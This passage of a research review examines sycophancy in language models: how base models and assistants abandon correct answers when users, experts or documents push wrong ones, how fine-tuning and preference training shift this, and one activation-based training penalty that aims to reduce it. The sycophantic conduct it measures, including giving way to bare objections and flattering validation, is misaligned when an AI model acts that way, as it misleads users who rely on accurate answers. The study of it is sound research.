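Other fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues (2024) that training on questions a model can already answer makes it rely more on memory and less on the text it is given. The result depends on the mixture of examples, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports that this mixture is hard to get right. When the examples to answer and the examples to decline came from different sources, models learned to recognise the source instead of judging whether the document contained the answer.

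These studies show that developers can train a model to follow documents, but not that such training explains why widely used assistants defer to text, since their makers rarely publish the full set of training examples. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* also found that most of the 39 models it tested made up answers when a document didn't contain one, so grounding evidently constrains them only partly.

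Grounding also fits some of the earlier results poorly. Kumar and Chopra found that models followed the same endorsement more often in a note above the question than in a retrieved document, but the document should have had more influence if grounding were the main cause. Examples that reward a model for following every passage also give it no reason to prefer a physician to a student, or a government agency to a stranger on social media.

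## Do models defer before they are trained as assistants?

In the idealised formula, preference training can only amplify a tendency that a model already has. Base models have not had this training, so they should show how much deference there was to amplify. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much they show. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither strengthened nor weakened this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of those tests on OpenAI's base models and found that they agreed with users little or not at all.

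Three studies from 2026 compare base models with the assistants that developers built from them. Their results also seem to disagree, partly because how often a model changes its answer depends both on how far the text shifts it toward another answer and on how strongly it favored its original answer.

### Why flip rates mislead

Suppose a base model prefers its own answer to a suggested wrong one by about 2.7 to 1. A professor's endorsement of the wrong answer multiplies that answer's odds by about 4.5, so the model switches. The assistant built from it starts out preferring its own answer by about 400 to 1, and the same endorsement multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 55. The assistant still prefers its own answer by about 7 to 1, so it doesn't switch. Someone counting only switches would conclude that training had eliminated the model's deference, even though the endorsement shifted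 the odds more in the assistant than in the base model.

The size of the push can also be misleading. Post-training often makes all of a model's probabilities more extreme. If it multiplied every log-odds by four, the base model's lead of 1 and push of 1.5 would become 4 and 6, but the model would change its answer on the same questions as before. A larger push therefore makes a model more likely to change its answer only if the push has grown by a larger factor than the lead.

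### The ranking of sources in base models

Yao and colleagues measured lead and push in 13 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training). The checkpoints come from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage runs from a base model to a released assistant with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model, so there are only four base models. Each checkpoint answered questions from four multiple-choice tests, first with no suggestion and then with 40 one-line suggestions that varied in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the wording.

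Post-training made every model much firmer, multiplying the typical lead by 2 to 20 depending on the model and the test, while accuracy on the main test rose by at most three points. Size mattered far less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter assistant. When a user suggested a wrong answer before the question, the assistants flipped less often than their base models, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as much.

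Yao and colleagues tested whether training changes which suggestions influence a model most. They chose ten comparisons, such as whether a professor has more influence than a stranger who is almost always wrong, and checked whether each came out the same way in the base model and the released assistant. Across five lineages and four tests, the two models agreed in 196 of 200 checks.

This is good evidence that post-training preserves the broad order, but weaker evidence that base models respond to fine differences in credentials. Only one of the ten comparisons is between two outside speakers of different standing. Three compare an endorsement with a sentence that merely mentions an option, and the rest compare the user with a professor or one wording with another.

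In one of the preserved patterns, users had more influence when they insisted on an answer than when they said it "might be" right, but a professor who "insisted" had less influence than one who "said" the same thing. A model could have learned this from human text, where writers often use "insisted" for a claim that somebody doubts. Rewarding a model for pleasing users gives it no obvious reason to make this distinction, and the base models already made it.

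Much of the apparent deference in these models is a response to the option being mentioned at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement of B. In the base models, a claim from the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention. A professor or the user added about 1 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7.

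### What post-training adds to the ranking

In the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, attributing an answer to a professor or the user raised its log-odds by 2 to 4 more than mentioning it without a source, compared with about 1 more in their base models. In the Llama-3.1 assistants, this effect stayed close to that of their base model. The Llama assistants also favored their own answers by larger margins than the base model did, so a professor was less likely to change their answers. These margins grew in the other three lineages too, so the larger effect there could partly or wholly reflect a general sharpening of probabilities.

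Post-training probably taught the Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more to take a source's record into account, rather than sharpening a tendency they already had. Base models of every size barely discounted a source described as nearly always wrong. The difference was at most 0.6 in log-odds and sometimes favoured the source. Sharpening would multiply that difference, and multiplying a number near zero can't explain the discount of 3.6 to 4.3 in the larger Qwen2.5 assistants. The discount was much smaller in other assistants, at 0.2 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.7 in the largest Llama-3.1 model. Still, a larger discount after assistant training is the opposite of what one would expect if the training simply made models trust everybody more.

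Larger models also gave more weight to experts relative to users. In the Qwen2.5 base models, the user had 0.5 more influence than the professor at the smallest size and 0.5 less at the largest. The assistants shifted in the same direction, from 0.25 in the user's favour to 1.8 in the professor's. This may help explain why Kumar and Chopra, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, found that sources usually outweighed users in much larger assistants. Because the shift also appears in base models, preference training can't be its only cause.

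Where the user falls in a base model's ranking depends on the format. In plain text, "I insist the answer is B" has no labelled speaker, so nothing identifies it as coming from a user. When Yao and colleagues added "User:" and "Assistant:" labels for the OLMo-2 base model, the user no longer had an advantage over the professor, but the professor still had one over an anonymous suggestion.

### Giving way in conversation

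All these suggestions came before the model had answered. Yao and colleagues also let the models answer first, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The OLMo-2 base model then stopped answering with a letter, which left three base models. On the main test, these kept most of their answers and almost all of the ones they held most firmly. The released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

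The difference was even larger when the user named an alternative. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it flipped 12% to 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers. When the same sentence came as a reply to the model's answer, it flipped 61% to 100%. The OLMo-2 assistant changed all of its firmest answers, but the Qwen2.5 assistant changed only about a quarter of its firmest, so firm answers can still be harder to flip after post-training. Base models changed their answers too, and the Llama-3.1 base model did so about half the time, however firm the answer was.

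Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to claims in the prompt during pretraining and to give way to objections during post-training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, cast doubt on the second claim. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages on short moral dilemmas. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, had the user disagree, and measured how often the model changed its verdict, subtracting the rate of changes after a neutral remark. Most lineages already gave way before post-training. Between base model and release, the rate of giving way typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

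Yao's models had chosen their own answers to factual questions, whereas Huang and Cai's were given moral verdicts that somebody else had written, which a model has little reason to keep. Huang and Cai also tested many newer models. The claim that post-training installs this behaviour may therefore be true of Yao's base models, which date from 2024, but not of all models.

### Thirteen kinds of pressure on 56 models

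De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) used more models and a simpler task in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one right and one plausible wrong option. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without pressure and also got right at least once in 20 attempts without seeing the options, so the models knew most of these answers fairly well.

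The table gives the average share of correct answers that flipped, over base models and assistants together.

| What the prompt adds | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| An expert endorses the wrong answer | 55 |
| A random person endorses it | 46 |
| A majority of people endorse it | 21 |
| The user believes it, from very unsure to very sure | 17, 24, 34, 47 |
| The user offers money for it | 33 |
| The user gives an identity or hints at a reward, but names no answer | Under 1 |

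The last row covers five controls, including one in which the user claims to be a professor. Such a title apparently has no effect unless the user also suggests an answer. None of the controls mentions the wrong option, so they can't show whether endorsing an answer matters more than printing it. A control like Yao's, which mentions the wrong option without endorsing it, would have helped. But when a very unsure user names the wrong answer, only 17% of answers flip, compared with 55% for an expert, so the expert's effect probably reflects much more than the printed words.

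The four levels of certainty also test emphasis, which Ni's hesitant and plain notes did not. Each step up in certainty added more flips than the one before, with 13 points added between moderately confident and very sure. Emphasis from the user does seem to matter, even if boosters in a scientific paper don't reliably sway an AI reviewer.

The broad ranking of pressures held in 52 of the 56 models, and at least 23 of the 56 were base models. Even if all four exceptions were base models, most base models would still share the ranking. This supports Yao's conclusion with different questions, different wording and many more models.

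### An effect that reverses with size

De Marez and colleagues matched 23 base models with assistants of the same family and size. On questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly, the base models flipped 23.3% of the time and the assistants 16.3%. The typical lead was 10.75 log-odds larger in the assistants, while the typical push was only 2.67 larger.

This matches the example with leads of 1 and 6, but general sharpening explains part of it. The assistants' leads were spread almost four times as widely as the base models'. When De Marez and colleagues measured each push relative to that spread, the difference in push was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the assistants' leads were still much larger. On this measure, post-training made models favor the true answer more strongly without making them clearly more or less responsive to pressure.

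Although post-training helped on average, it made some models, mostly small ones, more likely to flip. For each model, the researchers took the flip rate under whichever kind of pressure worked best. Post-training lowered this rate in 17 of the 23 pairs and raised it in six, five of which had models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models below 7 billion parameters, the increases were typically 42 percentage points, while the decreases were typically only 9. Small assistants gained only a modest lead and became more sensitive to pressure, so the lead often failed to keep them from flipping.

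The seven-point reduction was consistent across questions but not across pairs of models, and the comparison used only 87 different questions, so the figure isn't a general estimate of what assistant training does. A developer choosing a small open model can't assume that the assistant version will be harder to mislead than its base model.

Post-training also did not make users especially persuasive. Flips fell by 9.1 points when the pressure came from the user's belief and by 6.3 when it came from an expert, another person or a majority. The push grew more for outside sources (3.98) than for the user (1.75), although the difference disappears after the adjustment for sharpening. If training on approval were the main influence, one would expect users to gain the most persuasive power.

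### Base models that barely flip

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that base models hardly defer at all. The researchers tested five base models and their assistant versions with seven kinds of misleading cue. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped its answer 11 times, and its assistant version 5,953 times. In four of the five families, the base model had fewer than 5% as many flips as the assistant.

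Those counts aren't directly comparable, because a model can only flip on questions it first gets right. A case was usable if the model was right without the cue, then either kept that answer or switched to the one the cue favoured. The assistants in those four families had about 3 to 8 times as many usable cases as the base models. The rates in the table are flips divided by usable cases. The last two columns include only the cue in which the user suggests an answer, as in Yao's experiment.

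| Model | Usable cases, base | Usable cases, assistant | Flips on all cues, base (%) | Flips on all cues, assistant (%) | Flips on user's suggestion, base (%) | Flips on user's suggestion, assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 3,173 | 12,686 | 0.3 | 46.9 | 0.5 | 33.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 3,987 | 16,458 | 1.6 | 31.7 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| Mistral | 1,437 | 11,290 | 6.6 | 49.8 | 8.4 | 36.6 |
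| OLMo-2 | 3,707 | 11,046 | 7.6 | 64.7 | 7.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10,248 | 15,583 | 54.4 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 13.2 |

The gap between assistants and base models is smaller than it appears from the raw counts, but still very large. In four families, the assistants flipped far more often than the base models, but in Qwen2.5 the reverse was true.

The experiment doesn't test whether base models defer to a physician or a verified web page, because none of its cues credited an answer to an expert or any other outside source. Besides the user's suggestion, the cues were an irrelevant argument, an irrelevant fact, three kinds of misleading worked example, and a fake earlier reply in which the assistant chose the wrong answer.

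### Can both results be right?

Yao and colleagues suggest that their result and Gupta's can be reconciled. They think Gupta's result reflects what flip rates show after post-training, while the push reveals a ranking of sources that existed before it. This explanation fails for suggestions placed before the question. Base models have smaller leads, so the same push should flip them more often, as it did in Yao's own data. Gupta's base models flipped far less often, even though Yao tested four of the same five models. The difference in leads would therefore make the conflict between the two studies worse.

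The way each team asked for an answer is a more likely explanation. Yao and colleagues ended their prompts with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural continuation. Gupta and colleagues instead used the user's message to instruct the model to give a single letter, then compared the probabilities of the 16 letters from A to P. A base model may not follow that instruction, and its most probable letter may then have little to do with the question.

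Several details suggest that some base models chose the same letter whatever the question said. On one set of worked examples, four of them each kept 81 answers and flipped none, and four unrelated models would be unlikely to match so exactly otherwise. A model that always answers "A" is sometimes right, and a cue doesn't change its answer. Llama-3.1's base model also had only a sixth as many usable cases as its assistant version when users suggested answers on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Yet with Yao's prompts, the two models got similar shares of MMLU questions right, at 64% and 67%.

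Qwen2.5's base model is the exception that this reading explains best. It flipped about twice as often as its assistant version, and it had far more usable cases than the other base models, so it could evidently answer in this format. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used earlier Qwen assistants to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, which may have made it behave more like an assistant. That would explain why it could answer the questions, but it would also make Qwen2.5 a poor example of a model trained only on human writing.

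Base models also deferred in other experiments whose prompts began the answer for them. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) invented experts with names and universities, had them endorse wrong options, and ended each prompt with "My answer is". When several experts agreed, the Llama-3.1 base model chose their wrong answer 72% to 81% of the time. These figures include questions it would have got wrong anyway, but without a cue, a model that gets about 64% right would pick any particular wrong option only about 12% of the time.

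Nguyen's assistants deferred even more, at 90% to 91% for Llama-3.1 and 91% to 96% for the older Llama 3.0. The Llama 3.0 base model deferred 61% to 62% of the time. Post-training therefore increased deference in Nguyen's models but reduced flips in most of De Marez's pairs. The results may differ because the cues differed in strength. An assistant's larger lead can withstand a single weak suggestion, but several experts together may push the assistant further than that lead allows. Nobody has tested this by adding experts one at a time to the prompts of a base model and its assistant while measuring both the lead and how far the experts push the model.

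Researchers could fairly easily resolve the conflict with Gupta's result by repeating that experiment with "Answer:" at the end of each prompt and seeing whether the base models start changing their answers. Until someone does, the low rates are weak evidence that base models resist suggestions.

### Inside the base models

Gupta and colleagues also looked for deference in the base models' activations, which can be measured even when a model doesn't print a sensible letter. For each family, they tested whether a direction in the base model's activations could separate the questions on which the assistant had flipped from those on which it had resisted. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without Qwen2.5, the average score was 0.70 when the prompt contained the user's suggestion and 0.54 when it didn't. For five of the other cues, the averages were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without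 it.

The base models therefore registered an explicit suggestion, even in prompts where they rarely followed it. The test could also have missed some deference, because it only compared questions on which the *assistant* had flipped with questions on which it had resisted. A base model might defer on different questions. Huang and Cai found that the questions on which a base model yields predict very little about where its assistant will yield.

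Two assistants trained from the same base model, in this case Llama-3.1, can also differ sharply in how much a user's disagreement sways them. In one of Huang and Cai's dilemmas, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the probability that the assistant changed it rose from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, and from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant.

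Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, examined how a stated answer travels through Llama-3.1. They studied *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They gave the model a prompt that asserted a wrong answer, and replaced each head's output in turn with its output from the same prompt without the assertion. They measured how much of the correct answer's advantage each replacement restored. Seven of the ten heads that did most to carry the wrong assertion in the assistant were also among the top ten in the base model.

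The assistant's ten strongest heads each restored an average of 11.6% of the advantage, compared with 5.1% for the same heads in the base model. Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the components that carry a stated answer. But the figures are percentages of each model's total shift, so they show that these heads account for a larger share of the shift in the assistant. They don't show that the assertion shifts the assistant more than the base model. Choosing the heads that are strongest in the assistant also biases the comparison in its favour. The experiment is better evidence that the base model already has components that carry a stated answer than that post-training amplifies them.

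### How untrained is a base model?

A base model may have learned to defer from assistant-like text rather than from ordinary human writing, because developers now often add questions with model answers to the later part of pretraining, known as *mid-training*. In Huang and Cai's results for OLMo-3, a user's disagreement raised the flip rate by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage. Within 2,000 steps of training on a mixture that included such examples, the increase had reached 59 points. The developers would still call the result a base model, though it had already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

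The mid-training mixture changed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the instruction examples caused the rise. Another model, Apertus, had some instruction-style text in its pretraining but deferred fairly little until supervised fine-tuning, when its figure rose from 10 to 27 points. The stage at which the behaviour appears evidently depends on the developer's data.

Better evidence that deference comes from human text appears at the start of training. Huang and Cai cite a study that tracked OLMo-2 through pretraining and found that it began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion words and word fragments, out of trillions. At that stage, the model had not been trained on anyone's approval. It may have learned only that an answer mentioned in a passage is likely to appear again, which would fit Yao's finding that merely mentioning an answer had a large effect.

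### Inherited direction, trained strength

The evidence is fairly strong that pretraining sets the *direction* of deference. Base models already move towards an answer that appears in the prompt, and they usually move further when it comes from an expert than from a weak source. Yao's four base models and most of De Marez's show this. The only apparent counterexample is a study that tested no experts and probably didn't get proper answers from its base models. Training for approval therefore can't have created this kind of deference in those models. It is less certain that recent models learned it from human writing alone, because their pretraining includes text made for assistants.

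Post-training can strengthen or weaken deference. It usually increases the push towards the answer a text suggests, measured in log-odds, but increases the lead of the model's original answer even more, so most models above 7 billion parameters flip less often. Smaller models can end up flipping more. Post-training also taught some models to discount a source with a bad record, which their base models hardly did. Giving way to an objection after answering is the behaviour most plausibly caused by training as an assistant, at least in the models that Yao and colleagues tested.

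None of this separates the effects of preference training and supervised fine-tuning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) attributes sycophancy in three fully open model families mainly to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

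## Which part of post-training changes deference?

If deference comes from a tendency to please people, it should grow mostly during preference training, which trains the model to produce answers that raters approve of, and less during supervised fine-tuning, which only trains it to imitate example answers. Few developers release the model versions saved between these stages, so researchers can test this on only a handful of open models.

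Two studies of one such model, OLMo 3 7B, seem to contradict each other. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a minor part. But in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3 gave in to users more than twice as often after preference training as before.

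### Three models, stage by stage

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first measures how often a model gives up a right answer to a mathematics or medicine question when the user endorses a wrong one. In the second, users describe their own views and then ask for an opinion, so a model that leans neither towards the user's views nor away from them would score 50%. The third scores personal advice for habits such as validating the user's feelings and avoiding direct guidance. The table shows how often each model behaved sycophantically, in percent.

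| Test | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers given up | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Right answers given up | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Right answers given up | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
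| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Personal advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's opinions, and most of it came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. It is unclear why such rewards would make a model agree more with people's politics.

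Fine-tuning had opposite effects on different tests. It made the models far more reassuring, but all three fine-tuned models abandoned fewer correct answers than their base models did. On open requests for advice, Tülu 3's base model validated the user's feelings in 30% of replies and the fine-tuned model in 65%, compared with 19% for replies written by people.

The test of right answers comes closest to testing authority cues. The user's message took four forms: a plain assertion, an assertion "as an expert in this field", an assertion with an argument, and a citation of an invented journal article. Each form appeared both as a reply to the model's answer and as a note before the question. But the published rates pool all eight versions, so we can't tell from them whether preference training changed how the models respond to credentials or citations. The claimed expert is also the user,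 and a user's claim of expertise made little difference in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

The test also counted how often a model accepted a valid correction. Preference training led Tülu 3 to give up fewer right answers and accept more corrections (78.5%, up from 70.0%). OLMo 3 became slightly worse at both, with accepted corrections falling from 76.4% to 71.2%. Preference training can evidently improve or worsen a model's ability to tell good claims from bad ones.

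Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations that represents agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for fine-tuning.

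This is much weaker evidence than the test scores. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of math problems about people such as a farmer called Mr. Johnson, which have no obvious connection to sycophancy. Preference training also pushes a model towards one answer and away from another, which a count of examples doesn't capture. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

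### Why two studies of the same model disagree

Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, none of which named another option. Some objections were blunt ("That's wrong! Try again."), while others appealed to an expert, a textbook or research. The main results average over all 11. In an appendix, the researchers report six more objections that named a wrong option.

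The table shows the percentage of right answers that each model abandoned, in both sets of results and in those of Yang and colleagues.

| Model | What the user says | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | Objects, names no answer (Blank) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| OLMo 3 | Objects, names a wrong answer (Blank) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| OLMo 3 | Endorses a wrong answer (Yang) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
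| Tülu 3 | Objects, names no answer (Blank) | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Tülu 3 | Objects, names a wrong answer (Blank) | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Endorses a wrong answer (Yang) | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Separating objections that name a wrong answer from bare objections resolves most of the disagreement between the two studies. Every message in Yang and colleagues' test named a wrong answer. Preference training hardly changed how OLMo 3 responded to such messages in either study, but it did change how the model responded to bare objections. In Tülu 3, preference training reduced deference to both kinds.

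Blank and colleagues' rates for named answers are higher than Yang's, probably because their models had to answer immediately with a single letter. Yang's models could write out a solution, and they resisted much better in mathematics, where working through the problem can expose a wrong answer. The fine-tuned Tülu 3 gave up 28% of its right answers in mathematics and 80% in medicine.

The 97.5% average is relevant to deference to sources because one of the six objections was only "Someone thinks it might be" followed by a wrong option. For six rates to average 97.5%, each must be at least 85%, so OLMo 3 was already abandoning right answers for an unnamed person's guess before any preference training. That left little room for preference training to raise the rate, so these figures can't rule out that it strengthened the model's tendency to switch answers.

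Yao and colleagues also found the clearest difference between base models and assistants in their responses to bare objections, such as "Are you sure?" In OLMo 3, much of the tendency to change an answer after such an objection evidently comes from preference training. But a model that does this is not adopting anyone's claim, so we can infer little from the finding about how models treat verified web pages.

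### What a model learns from neutral comparisons

OLMo 3's preference data contains about 260,000 pairs of answers. In nearly half of them, the preferred answer always comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, because the developers assumed that the large model's answer is usually better. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models.

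The first kind of pair caused most of the increase. Training the fine-tuned model on those pairs alone raised its rate of giving in to bare objections from 12.5% to 38.1%, while training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone raised it to 21.1%. Blank and colleagues then kept the same prompts and answers but swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were preferred, and the rate fell to 0.6%.

They explain this with the mathematics of direct preference optimisation. When one model writes every preferred answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

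reward = ln(probability that the first model gives the answer ÷ probability that the second model gives it)

Training therefore moves a model towards whatever the first model does more often than the second. Qwen3-32B gave in to bare objections 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. The natural log of the ratio of these rates is about 3.1, a large difference for a student to learn from, even if no training example shows either model giving in.

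To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on answers from different pairs of teacher models. The log of the ratio between the two teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other methods of preference training had at least as large an effect as direct preference optimisation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate only to 21.3%, less than half of the increase from preference training, so much of that increase depends on the contrast with rejected answers.

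The same recipe worked on a second model, Tülu 3. Its original preference data came from a judge choosing among many models' answers, and training on that data made the model give in less often. Replacing those answers with pairs from the two Qwen3 models raised the rate at which it gave in to bare objections from 11.4% to 27.0%, but lowered the rate for objections that named a wrong answer from 71.4% to 59.7%. One round of training can thus make a model more likely to give in to a bare objection but less likely to accept a suggested answer, which is hard to explain if both changes come from a single tendency to please people.

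The result with swapped labels supports the same conclusion. That version of OLMo 3 almost never gave in to a bare objection, but it still abandoned 82% of its right answers when the user named a wrong one. Its accuracy on the full set of exam questions also dropped from 56% to 39%, partly because it often failed to answer with a letter.

### Looking for the cause in the data

Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate every pair of answers and found that the preferred answers agreed with users about as often as the rejected ones, which suggests that judges weren't simply rewarding agreement. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed the user's belief, that answer was preferred 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. The data therefore favored agreeing with users who were right and correcting those who were wrong, yet the model trained on it still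 gave in more often.

Direct examples of deference can't explain the increase either. Only 4% of the data consists of longer conversations, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 examples. In those examples, both answers comply with the request, and the preferred one is simply better written.

The researchers ranked the preference pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched the internal change that preference training had caused. When they removed up to 60,000 of the closest matches, the model gave in to social pressure about as often as before. Training on the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage giving in raised the rate by less than three points compared with training on a random 25,000.

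The amount of data mattered more than the choice of examples. The trained model gave in 14.3% of the time with 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen3 models, 27.3% with 50,000, and 33.0% with 100,000. Each pair seems to carry a tiny part of the difference between the two teachers.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, took up the same problem at the interpretability company Goodfire. They report that changes to the data or to the training objective alone failed to control this kind of sycophancy. They succeeded by adding a penalty based on the model's activations:

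total loss = preference loss + λ × average of (dependence on sycophancy)²

Preference training widens the margin between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. One method adds a penalty based on how much that margin depends on a direction in the model's activations that represents sycophancy. This method reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data, and the models kept their general abilities.

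The result suggests that preference training can cause sycophancy by teaching a model to use a concept it already represents. Training against an internal measure risks teaching the model to represent the concept in a way the measure misses. Fel and colleagues fitted a new linear probe after training and found that it could still detect sycophancy.

### Training changes which questions a model gives in on

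Two models might each abandon a third of their answers but on different questions, and comparing their average rates would not show the difference. Huang and Cai, who followed 741 checkpoints, therefore also compared the pattern of yielding across questions. They used each checkpoint's pattern to predict the released model's, after allowing for answers that a model would change even without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it matches perfectly.

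In the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, fine-tuned checkpoints scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and preference-trained ones between 0.78 and 0.97. Later reinforcement learning changed the pattern little. Results from assistants that other developers had built from the same base model poorly predicted the released model's behavior. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, 90% of the questions that most often swayed the preference-trained checkpoint were also among those that most often swayed the released model, compared with an overlap of 50% for another assistant built from the same base.

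Fine-tuning and preference training therefore both change where a model is vulnerable, even when the average barely changes. These scores don't show that preference training has the larger effect, because a preference-trained checkpoint is only one stage away from the released model and should resemble it closely whatever caused the pattern.

Five versions of OLMo 3 help separate the stages because their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning or preference training. The base model's pattern predicted the final one much better in these versions, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94. Reinforcement learning on its own seems to preserve more of what pretraining taught, although it too can change the pattern considerably. Huang and Cai caution that data, methods and length of training all change together between checkpoints, so they can tell when a change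 happened but not which of these caused it.

### Users against documents

Every study so far in this section measured how models respond to users. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on text from other sources. It tested 27 models on common sense and school mathematics questions, each in 13 versions. One version contained no claim about the answer, and the other 12 contained right or wrong claims from the user, a document, or both in either order. User and document claims had the same wording apart from the attribution.

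For each model, the study estimated how much a correct claim from the user or from a document multiplied the odds of a correct answer, then divided the user's figure by the document's. A ratio below 1 means that the document's claim helped more. The average ratio fell from 1.19 in the Llama base models to 0.85 in the assistants, and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 family. Post-training thus made the models rely more on documents relative to users, whereas training that mainly taught models to please users would be expected to do the opposite.

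But a lower ratio doesn't mean that documents became more persuasive. The table shows the multipliers for Llama 3.

| Size and questions | User, base | User, assistant | Document, base | Document, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, common sense | 10.0 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| 70 billion, common sense | 12.9 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 59.8 | 12.1 | 49.9 | 18.5 |
| 70 billion, mathematics | 42.6 | 4.1 | 53.3 | 6.0 |

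In three of the four pairs, the document's influence fell after post-training, and the user's fell further. In the fourth, the smaller model's answers to common-sense questions, both rose. In Qwen3 8B, both rose on both kinds of question when the model answered without reasoning first. When it reasoned first, its accuracy on mathematics questions without any claim present rose from 50% to 95%, and each source multiplied the odds by only about 3.

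The preference for documents also depends on how the claims are written. The figures above average two styles. When the claims only stated an answer, the ratio was about 0.85 across all 27 models. When GPT-4o wrote claims that mentioned details of the question, the ratio rose to 0.97 for common sense and 0.99 for mathematics, so the attribution hardly mattered. Real documents look more like the second style. In both styles, the "document" was only a label inside the user's message, so these results don't show how a model would treat the same text in a tool result.

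These ratios describe the effect of correct claims. Li and colleagues also measured how often models kept a correct answer when a source contradicted it, and how often they adopted a correct claim after getting the question wrong. On average, models kept correct answers only 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the questions and the source, and adopted correct claims 78% to 90% of the time. They resisted users slightly more than documents. Between two thirds and nearly all of the models, again depending on the questions and the source, were "impressionable", meaning that they usually accepted both correct and incorrect claims.

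### Can fine-tuning teach a model when to resist?

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two assistants, each in two ways. The first used plain questions and answers. The second used all 13 versions of the questions, including those with wrong or conflicting claims, and trained the assistant to give the right answer every time. The table shows the results in percent.

| Model | Extra training | Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | Adopted a right claim after a wrong answer |
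|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain questions | 38 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | Questions with claims | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 18 | 92 |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain questions | 31 | 88 |
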